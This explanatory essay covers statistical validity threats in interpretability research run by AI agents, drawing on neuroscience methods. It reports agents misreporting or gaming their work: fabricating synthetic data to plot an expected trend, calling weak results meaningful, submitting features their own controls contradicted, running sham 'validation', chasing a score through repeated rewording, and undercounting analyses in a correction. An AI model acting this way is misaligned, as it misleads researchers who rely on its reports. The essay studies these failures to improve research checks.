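# Validity Threats in Interpretability Research Done by AI Agents

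## How AI agents produce interpretability findings

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose how a network learns, but training sets its weights (the numbers inside it), and nobody writes down what those weights do together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes early work as largely manual, with researchers looking at individual neurons and reporting what each seemed to respond to.

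Much interpretability research can now run without a person at each step. An interpretability agent is a tool-using language model that chooses and runs experiments on a neural network and reports an explanation. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan called the field a "dream problem" for such agents. The experiments need only a model and computing power, the toolkits already exist, and a researcher can check many claims by intervening on the network. Tan argued that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

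### The objects and tools of the field

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", OpenAI's GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Interpretability researchers want to know how the network computes that answer.

Each layer of the network has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer, which transforms the information at each position. A component is any part that researchers can study separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A circuit is a set of connected components that, according to the researcher, carry out a particular behaviour. In the published account of the Mary and John task, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining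 name to the end of the sentence. The version of this circuit in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) has 18 heads in six groups.

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features: directions or units in the network's activations (the numbers it produces while processing a text) that appear to stand for a concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. If $h$ is the list of activations at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

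$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_f z_f d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $z_f$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training keeps $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ and most of the $z_f$ at zero. The dictionaries of features can be very large. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, had agents search 131,072 features for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT.

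A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property out of a network's activations, for example which of the two names occurs twice. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

Interventions address that second question. Ablation removes or neutralises a component's output, often by setting it to zero, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces the output with its value from another input. Suppose a researcher also runs the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher copies one head's output from this second run into the first and measures how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls. A large fall means the head carries something that distinguishes the two sentences. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations, $h \leftarrow h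 + \alpha d_f$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, to test whether the output moves towards the concept.

### Three degrees of automation

The simplest systems are fixed pipelines. A program collects the texts that most activate a neuron or feature, and a language model reads them and writes a label, such as "names of people receiving something". Humans choose the experiment, and the pipeline repeats it for every neuron or feature.

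A one-shot system gives a language model a batch of precomputed results about a component and prompts it to explain the component in a single pass. These results might include attention patterns, patching results and "logit lens" readings, which translate a layer's intermediate state into the words the studied model would predict from it. The language model can weigh these different kinds of evidence but cannot obtain more.

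An agent chooses its own experiments. In the benchmark of Tan, He and colleagues, the agent received a concept such as "Portuguese", wrote its own test texts, submitted up to 64 of them at a time, compared features, and decided when to stop. In *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the system also forms the hypothesis. A person supplies a topic, and separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments from a library of 32 methods, verify the results and send weak ones back for revision. In one of its findings, zeroing a single attention head in Pythia-1B, a small open model, cut the model's accuracy at reporting what another person believes from 0.86 to 0.34, while zeroing random heads changed little.

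This freedom puts readers of the results at a disadvantage because they can't work out beforehand how many analyses there will be, as they could with a fixed pipeline. The number and type of analyses an agent runs depend on the results of earlier ones.

### Where errors enter an investigation

Validity is how well the evidence supports a claim. A true claim can still lack valid support if the experiment behind it would have given the same result had the claim been false.

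A measurement error occurs when a number does not reflect the quantity it is supposed to, as when a patching script edits the wrong token. A selection error occurs when the results influence which prompts, components or runs reach the final report. An interpretation error is a conclusion that goes beyond sound numbers, such as inferring that a network uses information because a probe can read it. These errors call for different checks. Reading the code may expose a wrong token position but will not reveal ten discarded runs, and a full list of runs does not settle whether the conclusion follows from them.

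Haklay and colleagues built an agent for work such as studying one attention head in the Mary and John task. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

The agent begins by reading existing results and sees, say, that the head puts most of its attention on "Mary" when the model reaches the end of the sentence. Choices about measurement have already shaped those results. Models tend to put a lot of attention on the first token whatever the text, so Haklay and colleagues drop that token and rescale the rest. Another choice is how to summarise a feature's activity over a whole text. Tan and colleagues describe a feature for Portuguese that reached 5.56 on one loanword in a control text but only 2.96 on a full Portuguese sentence. Taking the highest single token therefore ranked the control above the Portuguese sentence, and averaging the three highest tokens corrected the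 order.

Next the agent writes down hypotheses, three to five in the Haklay system. The head might copy the name that occurs only once, or it might copy the first name in the sentence. Both hypotheses predict "Mary" here, so every result so far fits both. If the agent lists only one, it may confirm that one with evidence that supports the other equally well. The agent can also draw a hypothesis from published literature in the language model's training data rather than from the experiment.

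A good test uses an input for which the hypotheses predict different outputs. One such input is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", because the first name mentioned is now "John" and the name that isn't repeated is still "Mary". Agents can design such tests. In the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate feature for the concept "cat" that scored 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.54, and rejected the feature because it responded to the letters "cat" rather than the concept. Agents can also run tests that cannot fail. Chenhao Tan describes an agent whose "validation" ran no real experiment and only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had started from.

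Selection enters at the revision stage, when the agent keeps, changes or drops its hypothesis after each result and usually also decides when to stop. An agent that tries several sets of prompts and stops at the first clean result will sometimes report a finding that arose by chance. Claude Opus 5 tested an average of 80.2 features per investigation and GPT-5.6 Sol tested 20.2, and both submitted one feature each time. Broad screening is not a flaw in itself, and the benchmark scored every submission on texts that the agents had never seen, a check that ordinary research projects lack unless someone sets it up.

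In the last step, writing the report, the agent can misread or play down its own results. On a task about clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose a feature that scored 70.25 on a medical history containing no symptoms, and its report treated that response as negligible. Claude Opus 5 wrote well-matched Portuguese, Spanish and English sentences, then submitted a "Portuguese" feature even though this control showed that the feature was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) likewise reports that stronger agents usually start with well-grounded hypotheses and fail mainly in the validation loop.

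### What practitioners report

The most detailed account from daily use is *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) by Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools. Its staff had worked with research agents for several months. They note that a software agent can keep working until its tests pass, but a research agent has no comparable check that an experiment is complete or its result correct. Researchers rely on experience to judge when to accept a null result and when a result looks too good to be true. Goodfire found that agents lacked this experience and leaned towards optimism.

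An agent that could not download a dataset generated synthetic data and plotted the trend it expected. Agents described an F1 score of 0.5 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) as "meaningful signal", or built a write-up around the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. They also accepted 100% accuracy without question when a bug had produced it.

Goodfire also reports strengths. Its agent, asked only to "find interesting" features in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, picked out one that tracks ribosomal RNA. Human researchers had already reported that feature in a preprint, so this is better evidence that the agent can run such a search than that it can discover something new. Agents also benefit from broad knowledge. They recognise TAA, TAG and TGA as the triplets that end a gene's protein-coding sequence, which a machine-learning specialist might miss. Goodfire also found that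 agents proposed surprisingly good follow-up experiments.

Agents that work in scripts leave behind folders of near-identical files, so Goodfire gives them notebooks, which keep code, output and commentary together and make results easier to trace. It also has a second agent review the work, during or after the process. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire also suggests running several agents on the same question and treating agreement as replication. Agreement is some evidence for a finding, but agents built on the same language model can make the same mistake.

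Human checking remained the bottleneck. Goodfire calls the resulting backlog of unreviewed experiments "shallow" validation debt because it does not stop anyone from working on related questions, whereas unreviewed software can be hard for its owners to move away from. The debt stays shallow only until someone builds on an unreviewed result.

Goodfire expected many of these behaviours to fade as language models improved, but newer evidence only partly supports this. In 2026, Tan, He and colleagues tested ten agents three times each on 20 tasks. The best agent came close to the expert reference at finding features that separate a concept from similar texts (92.91 against 98.92 out of 100). The gap was much larger for the causal work of finding features that push the model's output towards the concept, where the best score was 31.47 against the reference's 57.75. The agents also still often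 misread their own measurements. The benchmark covers only single features in one model.

Wang and colleagues asked Mechanist and two other systems to test the central claims of 16 interpretability papers without access to the papers or their code. Three human experts scored the work. Mechanist received 92.2% for carrying out experiments and 83.3% for designing them, its lowest score. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, scored roughly 9% to 13% lower across the four dimensions. Scores from language-model judges differed less between the systems, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the experts noticing subtler errors of method. Mechanist's developers ran this evaluation themselves, and they still recommend that people set the goals and the evaluation criteria.

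Goodfire now sells its research agent, Silico, for $1,000 a month. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, argues that swarms of agents suit research on large models because the models are too complex for any person to hold in mind. Balsam has a commercial interest in this claim. The interview compares Silico's user to a professor with a hundred graduate students and says the user needs to be able to open any result and inspect the code behind it.

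### Why neuroscience is a fair comparison, and where it breaks down

Neuroscientists also infer mechanisms from large numbers of indirect measurements, and they have had decades longer to learn how such inferences go wrong. The two fields often use the same methods. For example, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which a researcher trains a classifier on patterns of activity in a brain scan. The comparison depends on researchers in both fields drawing the same kinds of conclusion from the same kinds of data, so it holds even if networks do not work like brains.

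Interpretability shares methods with neuroscience, and some of the same problems. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange between the two fields, notes that interventions can tie a function to the wrong part of a network, and that simplified summaries of activity can fit the original data but fail on new data. It adds that, in the worst case, fully understanding a circuit requires a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even counting only whole attention heads, GPT-2 Small has 144, which makes about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible subsets to ablate, so somebody has to choose which few to try. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argued that neuroscientists had little empirical evidence that their standard tools work, and proposed testing them on artificial networks.

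Neural networks are much easier to study than brains. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that a researcher can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs without noise, read every connection and its strength, and easily ablate neurons. Researchers at different institutions can also study exactly the same network, whereas no two brains have the same neurons and a laboratory soon loses access to the ones it has recorded. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's report on a conference talk by Olah, adds that researchers can freeze a language model, reset it and run far more tests than on a mouse. They can also randomise its weights and repeat an analysis on a network that has learned nothing.

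Results can still depend on chance even when the recordings are exact. The 20 prompts that Haklay and colleagues supplied for each task are a sample of the sentences they could have used, and a different 20 might support a different explanation. Experiments that take little compute are also easy to run in large numbers, and running more of them makes it more likely that at least one will give a misleading result by chance.

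An AI agent's whole search can also be logged, which is an advantage over a human scientist in any field. In the benchmark, the logs show that Claude Opus 5 repeatedly wrote texts to test the expert reference feature directly, while Claude Sonnet 5 relied more on the initial ranking. Their submissions alone would suggest similar care, because the two models chose that feature about equally often. A log also shows whether a reported ablation was ever run. But someone has to keep the log, and replaying it means rerunning the recorded experiments. Giving the agent the same question again starts a new search, which may take a different route and reach a different answer.

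## Circular analysis and held-out tests

Circular analysis, also called double dipping, means using the same data both to select what to study and to measure or test it. An interpretability agent does this when it ablates every attention head on one set of prompts, picks the heads with the largest effects, and reports those same effects as evidence that the heads matter. The usual protection is to test the claim on held-out data, which was not used to form, choose or tune it.

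### Why selection inflates a result

Suppose an agent measures the effect of ablating each of 1,000 components, and none of them has any true effect on the behaviour. The measured effects still won't all be zero, because the agent averages over a limited sample of prompts, and chance pushes some averages up and others down. The standard error is the typical size of these chance deviations. Measured in standard errors, the 1,000 results follow a bell curve centred on zero.

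The agent keeps the top 10, which is the top 1%. On a bell curve, 1% of values lie above 2.326. The average of those values is the height of the curve at that point, $\phi(2.326)$, divided by the share of values beyond it:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid Z > 2.326] = \frac{\phi(2.326)}{0.01} = \frac{0.0267}{0.01} \approx 2.7$$

The ten components have an average effect of about 2.7 standard errors on the data the agent used to choose them. On fresh prompts, each has an expected effect of zero, so their average should also be near zero, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ if their errors are independent. An agent that tested the ten on the same data as though it had named them in advance would find an average more than eight standard errors from zero ($2.7/0.32$).

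Selection exaggerates real effects as well. If the true effects varied across components as much as the errors do, the top 1% of components by measured effect would average about 3.8 standard errors on the original prompts and 1.9 on fresh ones. Their effects would be real, but on average half of the reported size would be due to chance.

Because recordings from a network are exact, rerunning the experiment on the original prompts reproduces the 2.7, and only new prompts can expose it.

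### The argument in neuroscience

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity from blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. Researchers usually pick a subset of voxels for closer analysis. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) explains how this selection can bias the results. Every measurement mixes a true effect with noise, so a researcher who selects the voxels that respond more to stimulus A than to stimulus B favours voxels whose noise happens to point that way. If the researcher then compares A with B in those voxels using the same data, the same noise inflates the difference. Selection does not cause this bias if the later statistic is independent of the selection criterion when there is no true effect, as when the researcher picks a region by its anatomy alone.

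Their first demonstration used real scans of volunteers who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers chose voxels using all the data, then split the data into training and test runs, and tried to decode both the category of the object and which judgement the volunteer was making. Both accuracies exceeded 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers, because the test runs had already influenced the choice of voxels before the split. When the researchers selected voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy also fell to chance for the judgement, but fell only to about 75% for the category and remained significant.

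In the other demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They selected voxels carefully, comparing A with D and correcting strictly for the number of voxels tested, and then compared A with B in the selected voxels. This test found a difference in 20 of 100 simulations, although no true difference existed and a valid test would have found one in about 5. Voxels at the edge of the region had entered the selection partly because their noise was high during condition A.

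Under the policy they proposed, a researcher first decides whether the study needs selection, since the alternative is to report every location and correct for the number of tests. An agent studying GPT-2 Small can report the effect of every attention head. If the study does need selection, the researcher may use all the data after showing that the result is independent of the selection criterion. A researcher who can't show this should select on one part of the data and test on another.

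A selection criterion that seems independent of a later test can still bias it. For example, suppose voxels are selected by their total response to conditions A and B, then tested for a difference between the two. If the experiment has fewer trials of B, the average for B is noisier, so selection favours voxels whose responses to B were high by chance, which biases the measured difference.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were false, since the distortion may be small or may not affect the central result. They observed that circularity "beautifies results", which makes a paper more attractive to its authors, reviewers and editors.

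### Inflated correlations and the replies

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from numbers that looked too good. Studies were reporting correlations above .8, and in one case .96, between brain activity and personality measures. Noise in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate, even if the underlying traits match perfectly:

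$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" (Vul et al., 2009) puts the ceiling on observed correlations between personality measures and brain activity at about .74, given reliabilities of about .8 for personality scales and .7 for fMRI. It also reports a survey that asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had computed their correlations. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels above a threshold, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

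To show what this procedure can do, Vul and colleagues compared temperature readings from a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 financial instruments over ten trading days. They then averaged the best matches and reported a correlation of −0.87 between the temperatures and that set of stocks.

The journal printed several replies. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that a search of the whole brain is a valid single-step test of where a correlation exists, and that the coefficients reported afterwards only describe what the test found. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, said that Vul and colleagues had overstated their argument and that the field already knew its valid points. Vul and colleagues answered in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly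 high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009) that every commentator accepted that the correlations were inflated and disputed only the size or importance of the inflation. They also quoted papers that had treated the coefficients as real magnitudes, including one that claimed a brain measure explained 74% of the variation in a trait, against 16% for a questionnaire.

In the only available reanalysis with independent data, the correlation fell from about .81 to about .56, which reduced the variation explained from about 66% to 31%. A single case does not establish the typical inflation, which depends on sample size, noise and the number of voxels.

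Yarkoni (2009) attributed inflated correlations more to small samples than to circular analysis. In one example, the true correlation is .4 in each of ten brain regions and a study has 20 subjects. At the strict threshold needed for ten tests, only correlations of .6 or more count as significant, so the study detects each effect 13% of the time, and the significant correlations average .69. This inflation occurs even when the researcher defined the regions independently. Similarly, a small held-out set gives inflated estimates if the agent reports only the results that pass, so the agent has to report every result.

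### Feature descriptions

Delphi, a fixed pipeline from the research group EleutherAI, is a common tool for describing sparse autoencoder features. A language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and a scorer then uses the description to predict which sentences or words activate the feature. But if the description is written from the texts that activate the feature most strongly and scored on similar texts, it can score well and still fail on most of the texts where the feature is active.

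The scoring rule also affects which description of a neuron seems best. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to dogs and cats. If the score counts only how often the neuron fires on things that fit the description, "dog" gets a perfect score. If it counts only how many of the neuron's activations fit the description, "animal" does. Only a score that combines both identifies "pet" as the best description. A test that uses only texts chosen because the neuron was active cannot show that "animal" is too broad.

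Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, checked Delphi's descriptions by hand. They took the first 50 features of an autoencoder trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and compared each description with one that a person had written. They judged that 19 of the 50 (38%) failed:

| Reason for failure | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Too narrow or too broad | 7 |
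| Described the inputs when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One of the wrong descriptions was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". The 38% is the share of descriptions that fell short of Parkhamchuk and Payne's standards, which included brevity, and it comes from one layer of one model. Still, their explanation for the scope failures fits the argument about selection. More than 98% of a feature's activations lie below the top range, where the pattern is much noisier.

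Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that most interpretable features have good sensitivity, although this research has been cited for the claim that most have poor sensitivity. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 activating texts, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

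Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature. They called 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. The estimate covers only about a fifth of the features sampled, because Tian and colleagues dropped rare features and those that stopped responding when they shortened the text. They generated the texts without using a description of the feature, so a low score reflects the feature itself. A "harmful requests" feature with a low score may have a sensible label and still miss many harmful requests, and a reader could not tell this from its top examples.

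Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could test and revise its descriptions, and gave it the score as feedback. On one feature, it ran five rounds of hypothesis tests, then reworded the description 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain without investigating further. It rarely used its steering tool, which could have shown how a feature affects the output, because the results did not raise the score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both Delphi and the agent. Because the script chose each description by its score, that score is no longer an independent measure of quality.

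On the 27 features that all three methods described, the human experts' descriptions were the worst at predicting which sentences activate the feature. They averaged 67.6%, against 81.6% for the agent's and 83.8% for Delphi's. For a feature that responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while the fuller human description scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the features limit the scores, and they also think the scorer handles careful qualifications badly. Either way, an agent that optimises this score has little reason to look beyond the obvious pattern.

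### Circuits, settings and self-written tests

A circuit search keeps the connections that seem to matter on its discovery prompts, so faithfulness measured on those prompts includes whatever the search fitted by accident. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) kept 100 discovery prompts per run separate from the evaluation prompts, ran each method with 30 random seeds per task, and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. The circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes performed worse on held-out prompts. In one setting, choosing the better-scoring circuit in such cases lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points compared with the other circuit, which the search had also found.

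Choosing a layer or a steering strength by its test score is also selection. Suppose an agent trains a probe at each of 20 layers to answer a yes-or-no question, and no layer contains the answer. With 100 test prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The best of 20 independent accuracies would average about 59%, even though the true accuracy at every layer is 50%. Accuracies from neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. The agent should choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its accuracy on another.

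Some agent designs make circular analysis part of the procedure. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) instructs the agent to select the feature with the largest effect and then explain it, which makes that effect size an overestimate. In *From Input to Output* (2026), the agent uses evaluation results to revise its explanations, and the system saves successful revisions as reusable skills. This is a sensible way to improve an explanation, but the final score is fair only if it comes from texts that the loop never used.

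When an agent writes new test prompts, it avoids the chance patterns in the old ones, but it still knows the hypothesis and chooses what to test. If it believes that a feature represents video, it will tend to write sentences about videos, and these cannot show that the feature responds to any kind of recorded evidence, not only video. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), like the one that Haklay and colleagues built, also decides when to stop. Its instructions are to keep testing until it is confident, so its confidence depends on tests that it chose.

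Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could also write examples that should not activate the feature, matched pairs that differ in one element, and examples designed to disprove the hypothesis. In the video case, sentences about music videos did not activate the feature, which led to a corrected description. Such tests help, but the agent still chooses which alternatives to consider. The tests would be stronger if a second agent wrote the prompts without seeing the first agent's results.

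Exploration and testing also become hard to tell apart over time. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers alternating between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" statistics for months, until they lose track of which came first. An agent can do the same within a single run, although a complete log would record the order.

### How a held-out test works

Someone other than the agent sets prompts aside before the investigation starts and keeps them where the agent cannot read them. The agent explores the remaining prompts freely. It then fixes its full claim, including the components or the description, the measure, the expected direction of the effect, and the result that would count as failure. The evaluator tests the claim once on the held-out prompts and reports the outcome with its standard error.

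*Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* shows held-out testing working. The study searched the whole brain in half of its data and found a negative relation between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex. The researchers then preregistered (publicly recorded) that prediction before analysing the other half, where the relation did not appear.

When data are scarce, a researcher can use cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and tests on each part in turn after fitting on the rest. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the researcher must repeat the selection in every round. An agent that uses all the prompts to pick its ten heads and then cross-validates only the final probe repeats the error in their first demonstration.

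Near-duplicate prompts undermine a held-out test even when researchers follow these rules. If 1,000 copies of the Mary and John sentence with different names are split at random, nearly every held-out sentence has a near-duplicate in the discovery set, so the test measures little beyond the effect of changing names. A better split keeps all versions of a template on the same side. Kriegeskorte and colleagues similarly recommend splitting fMRI data by whole scanner runs, because neighbouring measurements resemble each other. A program can also check generated text for copying. Tian and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens that each new text shared with the originals. Runs of five or more tokens occurred in 3.1% of these pairs, compared with 3.7% of pairs of original texts.

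Even without duplicates, a held-out set can be too narrow to support a claim. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) used 500 prompts to find a circuit for comparing numbers and another 500 to evaluate it. All the prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year. A good score supports a claim about sentences of that form, but not a claim that the circuit compares numbers in prices, ages or arithmetic.

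To test a broader claim, researchers need prompts that differ in ways that should not matter if the claim is true. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, pairs the Mary and John task with a version that uses two-sentence contexts and measures how well the circuit transfers. It also repeats the search on different random samples of prompts to check whether the search finds similar components each time.

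A transfer test is informative only if the circuit works on the prompts it was found on. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a GPT-2 circuit, found on one word order of the Mary and John task, whose faithfulness was −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on another. Both scores are close to zero, so comparing them shows nothing about generalisation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that a good average can also hide failures on individual inputs, and cites evidence that circuits generalise poorly to examples chosen to break them.

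### When many agents use the same held-out set

A held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes machine-learning competitions in which teams submit a model, see its score on hidden data, adjust the model and submit again. The teams never see the data, but each score reveals something about it, so scores can keep rising while true performance stays the same. A team of agents that shares a held-out set and a record of past results has the same problem, even if each agent submits only once, because later agents learn from earlier scores.

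*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect of reusing a held-out set on random data. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 variables and a label assigned by coin flip. The simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Any classifier's true accuracy on such data is 50%, but this one scored more than 63% on the held-out set because the analyst had already used that set to choose the variables.

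Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a measure with values from 0 to 1, such as whether a feature description makes the right prediction on a prompt. The algorithm compares the measure's average on the exploration data with its average on the held-out data. If the gap is below a threshold plus some random noise, the algorithm returns only the exploration average. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out average with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning results.

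With a threshold of 0.04, for example, Thresholdout would normally return 90% for a description that is right on 90% of exploration prompts and 88% of held-out prompts. If the description were right on only 62% of held-out prompts, Thresholdout would return roughly 62% and use up one unit. The noise keeps any single held-out prompt from influencing the answers much, which limits how far later claims can adapt to the particular prompts in the set. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the variables a real relation to the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

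The number of claims the held-out set can check grows exponentially with its size, provided that few of them fail, and the number of failures it can tolerate grows roughly with the square of its size. Even so, the theorem's formula requires about 17 million held-out prompts to check 1,000 claims with a budget of 10 failures and answers within 10 percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and their experiment used 10,000 examples and looser settings. A set of a few hundred prompts has no comparable assurance.

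*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that accepts a wider range of hypotheses and needs no special analysis for each type. Both methods need someone to control access to the held-out set and count every agent's failures toward a single limit. Neither method can fix a set of prompts that are near-duplicates or follow a narrow template, because a guarantee about the held-out set extends only to prompts of the same kind. They also don't help when the agent recalls the published answer from its training data.

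For many interpretability questions, it is simpler for the evaluator to write new prompts for each claim and use them only once, since prompts cost far less than brain scans. The reusable holdout is more useful when suitable texts are scarce, as with real medical records or rare failures of a deployed model.

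## Many analyses, one reported result

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared activity during the photographs with activity at rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 differed significantly, and some of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

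A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no true effect. Bennett and colleagues counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001, a strict threshold for a single test. Across 8,064 voxels, chance alone would produce about eight such results. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained.

The previous section dealt with selecting components within one analysis. An agent can also repeat the whole analysis with other prompts, measures or settings and report the version that worked. If each of $m$ independent tests has a probability $\alpha$ of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

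$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^m$$

If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tests is significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. Analyses of the same prompts tend to agree, which lowers this chance, but an agent can always run more of them.

### Corrections and the list of tests

A family-wise correction limits the chance of even one false positive across a list of tests. The Bonferroni method divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 100 tests needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less instead of 0.05. The Holm method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next smallest with 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

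A false-discovery correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks 100 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank/100. If that is the tenth p-value, at 0.004 with a limit of 0.005, the researcher accepts the first ten results and expects at most about 5% of such discoveries to be false. This suits a broad screen whose results will be tested further, but a single headline claim needs a family-wise correction.

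Both kinds of correction assume that someone fixed the list of tests before seeing the data. Suppose an agent divides its prompts by word order, notices that ablating a head seems to do more in one half, and tests only that half. The corrections don't adjust for anything because the agent ran only one test, even though it would have tested the other half if that had looked better. A head with no effect therefore had two chances to produce a significant result, and the true false-positive rate is $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ rather than 5%. Statisticians call this problem forking paths, after the many defensible choices in an analysis that could each have produced the reported result.

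An agent that corrects its own result for multiple analyses can count too few of them. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol a well-known dataset on minimum wages and jobs in fast-food restaurants and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. The agent counted 26 analyses and applied the Holm method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. On random subsets of the same restaurants, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and at least a quarter of the runs chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. The original list was therefore too short for a valid correction. Across all these runs the agent reported 129 different analyses, and correcting for 38 would be enough to raise the p-value to 1.

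### One dataset, seventy teams

Human researchers also analyze the same data in different ways. In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020), 70 teams each tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans of 108 people making gambling decisions. No two teams used the same workflow.

For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. For three others about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. Many teams that disagreed had produced similar maps of brain activity before they applied their thresholds, so much of the disagreement came from late steps in the analysis.

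A reader who saw only one team's paper would not know what the other teams found. The study revealed the disagreement because all 70 teams had to report their results. A single agent can run 70 analyses in an afternoon and report only one of them.

### Asking an agent for a compelling finding

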